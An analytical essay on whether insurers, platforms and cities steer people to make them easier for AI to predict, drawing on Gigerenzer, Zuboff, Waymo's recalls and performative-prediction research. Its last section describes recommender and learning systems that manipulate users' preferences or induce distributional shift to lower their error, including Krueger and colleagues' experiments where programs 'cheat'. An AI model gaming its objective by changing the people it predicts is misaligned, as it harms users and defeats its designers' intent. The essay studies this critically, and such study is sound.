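# Making people predictable for AI: monitoring, reward and punishment in cars and cities

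## The argument and the terms it uses

"Telematics" is the general word for recording driving data and sending it elsewhere. Telematics insurance is motor insurance whose price depends on how the customer drives. The insurer fits a recorder to the car or has the driver use a phone app. The recorder or app logs how hard she brakes, how fast she goes, and when and where she makes each journey. A formula turns the log into a score, which raises or lowers her premium.

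Insurance priced on a driving score, recorded by a box in the car, can be a good bargain for a careful nineteen-year-old. Insurers often treat young drivers as one reckless group and charge them all accordingly, as the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer observes in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book on living with algorithms. A record of gentle driving gets her out of that group. The insurer also gains because it can predict her claims better, and more so if the score makes her drive more steadily. Others might want the record too. Gigerenzer imagines the same box reporting every instance of speeding to the police and deducting the fine from the driver's account. In a survey he ran, a third of adults favoured cars that send violations straight to the police, with more support among people over sixty and less among those under thirty. This raises the question of whom the score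 serves: the driver, the insurer, other road users or the state.

The same question arises wherever somebody runs a system that predicts what people will do, or acts on such predictions. That somebody may be an insurer, a carmaker, a platform, an employer, a city or a police force; "operator" covers them all. Several writers have argued that operators will try to make people easier to predict. In full, the argument has five premises:

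1. AI copes badly with uncertainty, and people are a main source of it.
2. An operator can cut its system's errors by improving the model or by making people more regular.
3. Monitoring people, and attaching sanctions to what the monitoring records, makes them more regular.
4. The operators of cars and cities have the means to do this and a motive for it.
5. The costs to judgement, privacy and autonomy call for limits.

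"Sanction" covers rewards as well as penalties, so discounts, fines and bans are all sanctions. Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims, but premise 5 is partly a value judgement, so a person could accept the first four and still welcome the result.

A death in 2018 illustrates premise 2. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. Forbes (2024), in a journal review of Gigerenzer's book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, remarks that an alert driver could have saved her by overriding the car, and that she would also have lived had she kept off the road. Engineers can respond to such a crash with learning, which means improving the model, here by training the car to recognise a person with a bicycle wherever one turns up. A city can respond with steering, which means changing people so that the model errs less, here by fencing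 the road and fining people who cross it. Forbes expects a good deal of steering because he thinks it unreasonable to expect the machines to make all the accommodations.

### Uncertainty, risk and conditioning

Premise 1 depends on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) explains it using the set *S* of all possible future states and the set *C* of all their consequences. A decision-maker who knows both sets completely is in a "small world". If she also knows the probabilities, she faces risk, as in a lottery. If she doesn't, decision theorists call the situation ambiguity. Under uncertainty in the strict sense, she does not know the sets themselves, or cannot know them because they change in unexpected ways, so a probability distribution over them means little. The argument about people does not need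 to separate ambiguity from strict uncertainty, so here uncertainty means any situation in which the possible outcomes or their probabilities are unknown.

A pedestrian at a kerb creates uncertainty because they may cross, wait, turn back, or do something no engineer listed. But people do not always create the same degree of uncertainty. An insurer with a hundred thousand drivers and decades of claims is close to a situation of risk when it estimates next year's total claims, but not when it tries to predict what one driver will do next Tuesday.

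Premise 3 draws on operant conditioning, which *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?* defines as the process by which consequences modify behaviour. B. F. Skinner and his followers studied it in detail. A consequence that makes a behaviour more likely is a reinforcement, and one that makes it less likely is a punishment. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* explains that "positive" and "negative" refer only to whether the consequence adds something or takes it away. A cash bonus that leads to gentler braking is therefore positive reinforcement, and a fine that leads to less speeding is negative punishment, since it takes money away. The definitions depend on results, so a discount that leaves driving unchanged is not a reinforcement. Premise 3 therefore needs evidence from actual drivers and streets.

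In *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, a Behavioral Scientist interview, Gigerenzer describes intermittent reinforcement, in which a reward follows a behaviour only sometimes and unpredictably. People who check their phones for "likes" are rewarded this way, and he says it makes the habit much more stable than a reward every time would. He thinks Skinner is a better guide to digital life than Orwell's *1984* because most users enjoy themselves and nobody has to coerce them.

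Some engineers now openly draw on Skinner in their designs. In *BEP-IM*, Zhang, Shuai and colleagues (2026) consider drivers whose vehicles collect road data for a platform. The drivers cluster in busy districts, leave outlying roads uncovered and tend to put in as little effort as they can. The paper describes the problem as a gap between "the randomness of participant behavior" and the system's "deterministic demand" for good data from everywhere. Its proposed remedy includes variable-ratio rewards, which come after an unpredictable number of good contributions, and a payment scheme that makes a missed target feel like a loss. Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulation, with drivers who respond to rewards as the model assumes, so the results are not evidence that real drivers would comply. The paper is still good evidence that engineers see human irregularity as something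 to engineer away.

### Who holds which premise

Gigerenzer's argument starts from his stable-world principle, that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data. Premise 1 follows from this principle together with the claim in his *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* that humans are often the greatest source of uncertainty. In a Wall Street Journal interview (Lewis 2023, *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*), he drew the practical conclusion that people who want the full benefit of AI must first make the world around it easier to predict.

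Gigerenzer's main example is the self-driving car. In a piece for the AI company Fractal, he predicts that cars able to drive themselves anywhere will not arrive, and that cars able to drive themselves only within restricted areas will spread instead. These need a stable environment and more predictable humans, and he thinks this may eventually mean that people are no longer allowed to drive. The notes to a later interview, El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, add redesigned cities to the forecast. A driving ban or a rebuilt street makes traffic regular by removing irregular drivers or narrowing what they can do, without conditioning anybody, so this kind of steering works even if premise 3 is false.

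This reasoning does not show that anyone will go to the trouble of making people regular, only that AI would work better if they were. Gigerenzer fills this gap with motives he already sees at work: insurers want to price drivers individually, police want evidence without the effort of speed traps, and technology companies want data to sell advertising. In an extract from the book, published by Rowe (2025) in *From the Page*, he calls the outlook behind much of this "technological paternalism", the expectation that people will let companies and governments record them minute by minute and trust that the records will improve the world. On premise 5, he told Lewis that transparency should be a human right, and in Gigerenzer (2025), *Making the digital world ours*, he asks for regulation together with better digital education.

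Shoshana Zuboff, a professor at Harvard Business School, starts her argument in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* with what businesses will pay for. In her account, Google at first used its records of people's searches to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, under pressure from investors, it also used them to match advertisements to users. Zuboff calls data beyond what the service itself needs "behavioural surplus". Companies use it to make "prediction products", which are calculations of what people will do now, soon and later, and sell them to businesses that profit from betting on behaviour. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, which shows how much advertisers would pay for better-aimed advertisements but not how accurate the predictions were.

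In Zuboff's account, competition then pushes the sellers towards more certain predictions. They first gather more data. When that is no longer enough, they gather more varied data, from roads, homes and bodies, and from signs of mood such as tone of voice. Finally they act on the behaviour itself, because they have found that "the surest way to predict behavior is to intervene at its source". She names three methods of doing this, which *The Language of Shoshana Zuboff*, a glossary of her vocabulary, briefly defines.

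Tuning uses subliminal cues, placed and timed for the greatest effect, such as a BUY button that appears on a runner's phone as her endorphins rise at the end of a run. Herding controls key elements of a person's surroundings to remove some alternatives. Zuboff's example is Pokémon Go, a phone game that led players to restaurants and shops that had paid for the traffic. Conditioning applies Skinner's procedure through software. One engineer told Zuboff that his company records behaviour, sorts it into good and bad, and develops "data pellets" that select the good.

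Most of the people Zuboff quotes build or use these methods for a living, so they have reason to think well of them. Even so, one of them, the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, talks of moving "just five percent" of people, which is worth money to a retailer but is far from a guaranteed outcome. Zuboff also maintains that the methods always work outside their targets' awareness. Behaviour-based insurance, one of her examples, fits that claim poorly. The early telematics insurer in Gigerenzer's excerpt explained its scoring in detail on its website, and a driver who wants the discount has good reason to read it.

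Gigerenzer and Zuboff agree about where things are heading, but different facts would prove them wrong. If AI learned to handle uncertain human behaviour well, the pressure that Gigerenzer describes would ease. The pressure that Zuboff describes would ease little, if at all, because her argument needs only the weaker claim that predictions fall short of certainty and that customers will pay extra for more of it.

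Larry Ellison, chairman and chief technology officer of the software company Oracle, welcomed the prospect of constant AI monitoring in a question-and-answer session at its financial analyst meeting on 12 September 2024 (*Financial Analyst Meeting 2024*, 2024). 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* prints his remarks at length. He described police body cameras that would never switch off and would stream video to headquarters, where AI would monitor it and alert a chief as soon as officers began to beat someone. Drones would follow fleeing cars. He said the police would behave, and added, "Citizens will be on their best behavior, because we're constantly recording and reporting".

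This is an argument about order. It relies on a loose form of premise 3, with good conduct in place of regularity. It is also an example of premise 4, since Ellison was addressing financial analysts, and *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state* (Hetzner, 2024) noted the business opportunity for Oracle. A year later, *Larry Ellison once predicted 'citizens will be on their best behavior'* (Ma, 2025) reported that the company had $455 billion in contracts. Ellison does not need premise 1, that AI is weak. His plan would fail if that were true, because software that cannot tell a beating from a scuffle would send the chief of police too many false alarms to handle. 404 Media objects to the plan on this ground, saying that false positives and mistaken identities are common across the technologies he would combine.

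### What a car and a street record

Most of the equipment is already in place. Modern cars have their own internet connection, and Gigerenzer reports that most models send the manufacturer data every couple of minutes, including the car's location, any hard braking, visits to filling or charging stations, how often someone moved the driver's seat, and how many CDs went into the player. Once the driver plugs in a phone, the car may also copy her contacts, emails, text messages and photographs. In the street, plate readers log passing vehicles, microphones pick up sounds that may be gunshots, and software analyses camera footage for faces and incidents. Home security cameras, police drones and the cameras on other people's cars also record what happens there; 404 Media mentions that investigators have subpoenaed footage from Teslas. Such networks are usually called smart-city sensing when software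 analyses their data automatically. Drivers can decline a telematics insurance policy, though the carmaker will still collect its own data, but pedestrians have no similar way to opt out.

### Safer, more obedient, more predictable

People who defend or attack monitoring often fail to distinguish three aims: making drivers safe, obedient or predictable. A safe driver seldom harms anyone. An obedient driver follows the rules that somebody has set. A predictable driver stays close to what the system predicts she will do, which may be to drive badly.

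Predictability, obedience and safety don't always go together. A man who does 60 in a 50 zone every weekday at ten past eight is easy to predict, but he is disobedient and rather dangerous. A woman who brakes hard because a child has run into the road does the safe thing, yet it may lower her telematics score. A nurse who drives home by the same route after every night shift is both predictable and law-abiding, but Gigerenzer points out that tariffs which penalise driving at night and in cities affect hospital staff who have little choice about either. He wrote in 2021 that the same tariffs almost never counted texting at the wheel, which is dangerous and entirely within the driver's control.

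Sanctions can even advance some of the aims while setting back another. Suppose a discount persuades a driver who used to speed on every trip to speed on only half of them. She is now safer and more obedient, but much harder to predict.

An insurer wants safe customers because they claim less, and predictable ones because it can price them accurately. Ellison wants obedience, whereas Zuboff says the companies she describes want behaviour that reliably leads to the commercial result they have sold, not compliance with social norms. For example, a restaurant that pays for Pokémon Go players to visit does not care whether they jaywalk on the way. A trial in which monitored drivers crash less often shows only that they became safer, but premise 3 also requires their driving to have become less varied.

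## Does AI need predictable people?

Gigerenzer's case for premise 1 starts with statistics. A complex model has to estimate many quantities from past data, and every estimate carries some error. As long as the future resembles the past, more data reduces the errors and the model's detail is useful, as in chess, Go or a routine factory process. When the world changes, much of that detail becomes out of date. In Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, he gives the example of Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for a method of choosing investments that requires estimates of the mean, variance and covariances of every asset's future returns. For his own retirement, Markowitz ignored the method and split his money equally. An equal split needs no estimates, so it has no estimation error, and Gigerenzer cites studies in which it earned more than Markowitz's method.

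His other favourite case is Google's attempt to track flu from search queries. The engineers tried 450 million algorithms on 50 million search terms and chose one that used 45 of them. The algorithm had learned from past data that flu comes in winter, so it missed the swine flu outbreak of summer 2009. The engineers responded by raising the number of variables to 160. Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared Google's algorithm with the simple rule that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. The rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google's algorithm by 0.38.

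The rule and the algorithm differed in their data as well as their complexity, because the rule used doctors' recent figures while the algorithm had only searches. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy, King and Vespignani (2014) combined the searches with official figures that were some weeks old and got better forecasts than either gave alone. The rule's fresh data probably mattered at least as much as its simplicity. Also, what changed in 2009 was primarily a virus. Premise 1 conflates two separate problems, unstable worlds and unpredictable people.

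Gigerenzer's practical conclusion that we must make the world more predictable to get the most out of AI also assumes that AI will stay bad at handling change. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman rejected that assumption. He saw no reason to set limits on what AI can do and advised replacing humans with algorithms wherever possible, in a comment that Gigerenzer quotes in his book's notes and Rowe reprints. A blogger, performativebafflement, complains in *human relevances last gasp* that the book came out in 2022 and so could not consider GPT-4 or anything later. The point about the date is fair, but the blogger's claim that people who take GPT-4's advice will lead better lives is a guess. Self-driving cars offer a better test, because Gigerenzer made a forecast about them and several years of driving have followed.

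### The forecast

The standards body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives, with varying amounts of help. At Level 3, the car drives, but a person must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no human backup within limits its maker sets, such as certain districts, roads or kinds of weather. A Level 5 car has no such limits.

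Gigerenzer told Fractal that, on this scale, Level 4 will spread but Level 5 will never come, because human drivers are too unpredictable for AI. He expects the cars to stay inside restricted areas, where people will have to adapt, perhaps to the point of giving up driving. Forbes describes what such an area can look like, with lanes reserved for autonomous vehicles and fully separate walkways for pedestrians. Gigerenzer told The Spectator Australia that he fears people will "adapt too much", but does not fear superintelligence.

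### Jaywalkers and pogo sticks

People have adapted to a new kind of car before. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes American city streets before the 1920s as places where anyone could walk and children played, and where the public mostly blamed the motorist when a car killed someone. In 1923, some 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a local law requiring every car to have a device that limited its speed to 25 miles an hour. Motor dealers and automobile clubs campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it.

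The industry and its allies then tried to change how pedestrians behaved. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was someone who didn't know how to cross a city street. Safety campaigns popularised the term, Boy Scouts handed cards to offenders, and in 1925 Los Angeles passed strict rules for pedestrians that other cities copied. Within about a decade, streets were treated as mainly for cars, and crossing in the wrong place was an offence.

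People often cite this history in support of Gigerenzer's forecast, and it does show that a city can quickly make its pedestrians more predictable. But it is evidence against his explanation, because the pressure on pedestrians did not come from a lack of intelligence in the drivers. The drivers of the 1920s were human and could read a pedestrian's intentions as well as anyone. The pressure arose because cars would have had to go slowly to share the street with pedestrians, and the motor industry did not want that.

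In 2018, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who sat on the board of the self-driving start-up Drive.ai, responded to critics who had been asking what a self-driving car would do if it met somebody on a pogo stick. He told The Verge that many teams could already handle a pogo stick at a crossing, and that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be dangerous anyway. He suggested that, instead of building AI to solve the problem, the industry should work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate.

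The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in a blog post, *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. He wrote that the industry had promised its cars would end traffic deaths, but now seemed to be promising this only if everybody else changed their behaviour. If that change was possible, he asked, why not make it now and save the lives without self-driving cars?

Brooks is right that a carmaker cannot take credit for safety that pedestrians provided. His objection is weaker against Ng's narrower point, since a human driver would also struggle with someone riding a pogo stick on a highway, and asking people to follow existing rules is much milder than writing new ones. But both men assumed that the cars of 2018 could not yet cope with the way people actually behave.

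### Waymo among unscripted people

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, now runs Level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The first part of Gigerenzer's forecast has held up so far, because the cars drive only where the company has decided they can. But they share ordinary streets with human drivers, cyclists and people who cross wherever they like.

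Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's own analysis, in which its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. With an 82% reduction, that implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 expected for human drivers. The analysis covers 271 million driverless miles, and Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) adds that the gap is wider for pedestrians and cyclists. Streets constrain the movements of these road users least, so the gap should be narrower for them if unpredictable people were the main obstacle.

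Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found a large difference, though a smaller one, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical because crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. That is a reason to distrust the exact percentage, but the benchmark would have to be very bad to produce a threefold difference if there were no real one.

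A car can avoid a child it never predicted if it passes parked vans slowly, watches every direction at once and brakes without delay. Driving this way is close to the robustness that Gigerenzer recommends for uncertain situations. The crash record therefore does not show that the cars are good at predicting people, and a machine may be able to work safely among people even if they are as hard to predict as he believes.

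### The freeway bar

Waymo got into trouble with its regulator on freeways, even though freeways should suit AI better than city streets. They have no pedestrians, cyclists or crossings, and everyone goes the same way.

ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) lists at least 13 times Waymo's cars drove into highway construction zones, six in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven in San Francisco in May. Some drove past signs saying the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, recalled the cars to change their software, and returned to freeways later in the year. Eight more cases followed between 1 October and 6 November.

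On 6 November Waymo updated its software again to keep cars away from closed lanes. Within days, three cars drove into lanes that a road crew had coned off, according to the federal recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). In the same period, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them.

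California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department's spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars kept entering zones where construction workers were present, despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo then suspended freeway rides across the country. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and that no car hit anything. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that at the end of November the company still had no remedy except to keep off freeways. The recall covered all 4,488 of its cars.

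In the construction zones, the problem was plainly a changed environment rather than erratic people. People had shut lanes that were open the day before, but they had done so in the normal way, with cones and signs. School buses are a similar case, since a stopped bus with flashing red lights is about as predictable as anything on a road. Federal investigators want to know why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after a software update that should have prevented it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

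The traffic break is harder to classify. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is a social behaviour as well as a matter of following rules, and that here the police had replaced the usual rules with a temporary one. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before meeting one and was confused, but slowed down anyway because a police car swerving with its lights on is probably not a signal to speed up. Waymo's second November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which one of its cars obeyed an officer's signal and then something blocked the officer from view.

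In these cases people were the source of the uncertainty, because they have the authority to make up a rule on the spot. To make them predictable, a state would have to stop its police from improvising or make them notify every car in advance. California has asked for neither. Potter writes that before the cars return, the department wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. For now, the state has taken the cars off freeways and left those roads to human drivers, which is the reverse of what Gigerenzer expects in the long run. He could still be right, because two rounds of software fixes failed to keep the cars out of closed lanes, and each failure makes it more tempting to change the road crews' habits instead.

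In January a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and this crash may fit premise 1 better. Two federal agencies are investigating it.

### How predictable people already are

There is little to gain from making people regular if they are regular already. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, took three months of phone records for 50,000 people and asked how well anyone could guess which phone tower a person would be near in the next hour. They first estimated each person's entropy *E*, the uncertainty that remains about the next location once the whole history of past locations is known. It was typically about 0.8 bits, which amounts to choosing between 1.7 places. If a person's record contains *N* places, the highest possible rate of correct guesses, Π, then follows from

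*E* = *H*(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

where *H*(Π) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability Π. With 0.8 bits and about 70 places, Π comes to 93%. The average in the study was 93% too, and almost nobody fell below 80%, including people who travelled a great deal.

That figure is an upper limit, not the accuracy of any actual algorithm. It is high in large part because people usually stay where they are from one hour to the next. When Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2017), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, looked instead at where a person would go when they next moved, the limit fell to 71%. A phone tower can also cover several square kilometres, so its location data is too coarse to help a car predict whether a man at the kerb will step out.

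People are much harder to predict over years. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams received data on thousands of American families from a child's birth to age nine, with almost 13,000 variables for each family. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. They barely beat a simple model that used four variables an expert had picked. This strongly supports Gigerenzer, since vast data and complex methods added almost nothing to predictions about people's lives.

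Psychology experiments fall somewhere in between. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) retrained a large language model on more than ten million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In nearly every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. It still predicted choices well after the researchers changed an experiment's cover story.

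Critics soon found limits to Centaur. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Centaur produced whole runs of behaviour by itself, they differed systematically from human behaviour. Liu and Ding (2025) removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, and Centaur still predicted well on some tasks, which suggests that it was picking up patterns in the answers without following the task. Such a model could fail once those patterns shift, as Google's flu algorithm did. Even a model that predicts experiments well may not predict pedestrians, who have far more options than a volunteer choosing between two buttons.

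### What is left of the premise

Premise 1 holds for forecasts of individual lives. A lender or insurer predicting how one customer will fare over ten years makes errors that more data has so far done little to reduce. An amended form of the premise also holds when somebody changes the rules without warning. For ordinary behaviour on ordinary streets, the premise looked reasonable in 2018 but is now mostly wrong. Waymo's cars drive among pedestrians with fewer crashes than human drivers have, and they did not need pedestrians to become predictable first.

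A better model therefore weakens the case that operators *must* change people, but they can still have reasons to want to. An insurer that could forecast a customer's claims perfectly would still make more money if she crashed less. A taxi company whose cars can stop for every jaywalker would still complete more trips a day if nobody jaywalked. The company has to pay for better software, while a stricter rule about where people may cross would mostly burden pedestrians. The motor clubs of the 1920s faced the same choice, and they chose to change pedestrians' behavior even though drivers were perfectly capable.

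## How changing people lowers a predictor's error

According to Premise 2, an operator can reduce its system's errors either by improving the model or by making people's behavior more regular. The algebra behind this premise also shows that changing people can remove a kind of error that improving the model does not.

Suppose an insurer wants to predict how many times a driver will brake hard next week, and knows only her age and mileage. Drivers of that age and mileage brake hard *f* times a week on average. Any one driver's week differs from the average by some amount *e*, which averages zero, so her actual count is *y* = *f* + *e*. The model predicts *p*. That number depends partly on which drivers happened to be in the training data, so let *m* be the average prediction over all the training samples the insurer could have drawn. The error then has three parts:

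*y* − *p* = *e* + (*f* − *m*) + (*m* − *p*)

To get the expected squared error, square both sides and take the average. The cross-products vanish, because *e* and (*m* − *p*) both average zero and are unrelated to each other. This leaves the standard formula:

expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + model variance

The noise variance is the average of *e*², the variation that age and mileage cannot explain. The bias is *f* − *m*, the true average minus the average prediction. The model variance measures how much the prediction would change with a different training sample.

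Statisticians usually take the drivers' behaviour as given and work on the model. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, asked what happens if the operator makes its prediction first and then changes the people. Suppose an intervention shifts the drivers' average by *d* and replaces the noise *e* with *e*′. The count becomes *f* + *d* + *e*′, and the same steps give:

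expected squared error = new noise variance + (*d* + bias)² + model variance

Say these drivers average ten hard brakes a week and the model predicts seven on average, so the bias is 3. Let the noise variance be 4 and the model variance be 1.

| Case | Noise variance | (*d* + bias)² | Model variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers left alone | 4 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| Average shifts by −3, weeks become steadier | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
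| Average shifts by −6, noise unchanged | 4 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| Perfect model, drivers left alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A warning tone that lowers the average to seven and makes the weeks more alike cuts the error from 14 to 3 without any change to the model. A harsher warning that lowers the average to four doesn't reduce the error, because the model is then wrong by just as much in the other direction. If the noise stays the same, lowering the average by any amount less than six reduces the error, and lowering it by three reduces it most.

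The model in the last row has no bias and unlimited training data, but its error is still 4, which is higher than the crude model's error on drivers who have changed. The insurer could try to reduce the noise by recording more about each driver, but extra data may barely help, as in the Fragile Families Challenge. Steering is therefore most tempting where predictions have stopped improving, which is also where premise 1 is strongest.

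Under this formula, a lower error doesn't require better driving. If the model had predicted thirteen hard brakes a week instead of seven, the bias would be −3, and the insurer would get the smallest error by making its customers brake hard three more times a week. Better driving can also raise the error. For the driver whom a discount persuades to speed on half her trips instead of all of them, the error of a model that always predicts speeding rises from zero to 0.5. Noise accounts for 0.25 of this and the shift in her behaviour for the other 0.25. Retraining the model would remove only the part due to the shift.

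The formula probably understates how much steering can lower the error. In the formula, the shift is the same whichever sample the model was trained on, but if an operator pushes people towards the model's actual predictions, the shift will depend on those predictions. If the operator could move every driver exactly to her predicted count, the error would be zero, including the part due to model variance. But Shmueli and Tafti point out that a model trained on little data gives unstable predictions, and that interventions aimed at them could be erratic in size and even in direction.

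### A risk score that comes true

Shmueli and Tafti illustrate the danger with a fictitious ride-sharing or social media platform that wants to sell drivers' risk scores to an insurer. The two firms agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the platform's app while driving, and to forecast it seven days ahead. The platform picks a sample of drivers for a demonstration, scores each one with a model it has already trained, and gives the scores to the insurer.

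During the following week, the platform adjusts the number, type and form of notifications each driver receives. Drivers with high scores get more of whatever draws them to the app, and those with low scores get less. Throughout the week, software compares each driver's app use with her score and adjusts her notifications accordingly. At the end of the week, the platform and the insurer compare the scores with what the drivers did. The scores look very accurate, partly because the platform has made its riskiest drivers more dangerous.

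The insurer wanted to know which drivers to avoid or charge more, and would much prefer all of them to be safe. It has learned little about how accurate the scores will be after it buys them. It will apply them to drivers outside the sample, whom the platform has not steered, and the accuracy will fall. If the platform goes on steering everyone, the scores will stay accurate, but the insurer will pay claims for crashes that its supplier helped cause.

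Companies often check claims about their customers with an A/B test, which splits people at random into two groups, treats the groups differently and compares the averages. Such a test would not detect the platform's steering. The insurer doesn't know which drivers the platform steered, and random allocation puts about the same share of them in each group. The steering therefore shifts both averages by about the same amount and cancels out when the insurer compares them.

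Shmueli and Tafti say that a customer would need the model's accuracy from before any intervention, but the platform supplies that figure too. A safer check would require the platform to hand over scores for all its drivers and let the insurer choose which drivers to examine after the week has ended. The platform wouldn't know in advance which drivers would be examined, so it would have to steer all of them or none.

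Their paper aims to provide a notation, and they say it offers no new evidence of what firms do. The scheme also looks better suited to a single sale than to a long relationship, since an insurer that compares scores with claims every year should notice the drop. It would be easier to hide in products whose buyers never learn the outcomes.

### Learning, steering and power

Researchers in machine learning study such effects under the name "performative prediction", where "performative" means that a prediction influences the thing it predicts. In a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a model's error into a part for learning and a part for steering. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a new one. D(φ) stands for the way people behave under the present model, and D(θ) for the way they would behave under the new one. The performative risk of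 θ is its average error on people after it has influenced them:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on people as they are now, which engineers reduce through learning. The bracketed term is steering, the change in error that comes from the change in people. If the warning tone came with the insurer's model, the first term would be 14 and the second 3 − 14 = −11. The equation is true by algebra, so it isn't evidence that any firm steers. It shows only that a reduction in error improves the score equally whether it comes from steering or learning.

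A firm can also steer people without meaning to. Most firms retrain their models on recent data, and if people respond only weakly to each new version, retraining settles on a model that best predicts the behaviour it has itself produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. The firm sees no reason in its data to change the model, even if a different one would have changed people's behaviour and made smaller errors.

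How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

*P* = max over actions *a* of the average over people *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*ₐ(*u*))]

Here *z*(*u*) is the data that person *u* produces now, *z*ₐ(*u*) is the data she would produce if the firm took action *a*, and "dist" is a distance measure chosen to suit the question, such as the difference in hours of video watched. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that the firm could cause with a single available action. The paper proves that this power limits the gain from steering, so a firm with little of it can do hardly any better than learn from existing data.

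In the paper's theoretical model, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power to change people's behavior, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. Real competition is rarely that perfect, but the result suggests that a telematics insurer with many rivals has less of this power than a city, whose residents cannot switch to a competitor's streets. Even a firm with a lot of power does not necessarily lower its prediction error, because it could change its customers a great deal and leave them harder to predict than before.

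### Could software find steering by itself?

In the cases so far, someone had to decide to steer people, but reinforcement learning may make that decision unnecessary. In this method, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. A recommender system rewarded for each click may learn to make early recommendations that change users in ways that bring more clicks later, even if its designers never thought of this.

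Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument about social media in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that Shmueli and Tafti quote, he says that the solution for an algorithm that maximises clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.

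Russell is right only if what people see changes what they like, some tastes are easier to serve than others, and the algorithm learns both facts by trial and error. Simulations can test only the third condition, because their designers have to write the first two into the simulated users.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the simplest test. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the most accurate guess for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and removes the whole variance of the first in the next round. This lowers the program's total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

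Ordinary training, which corrects the program after each error, almost never led to cheating, because it takes no account of the next round. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of the program learn side by side and copies of the best performers regularly replace the worst. They kept the same measure of success, but with large populations the programs often cheated.

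The same thing happened in their toy news service, whose simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw and came back less often if they disliked it. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner and also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left, which is partly why it had become easier to predict who would click.

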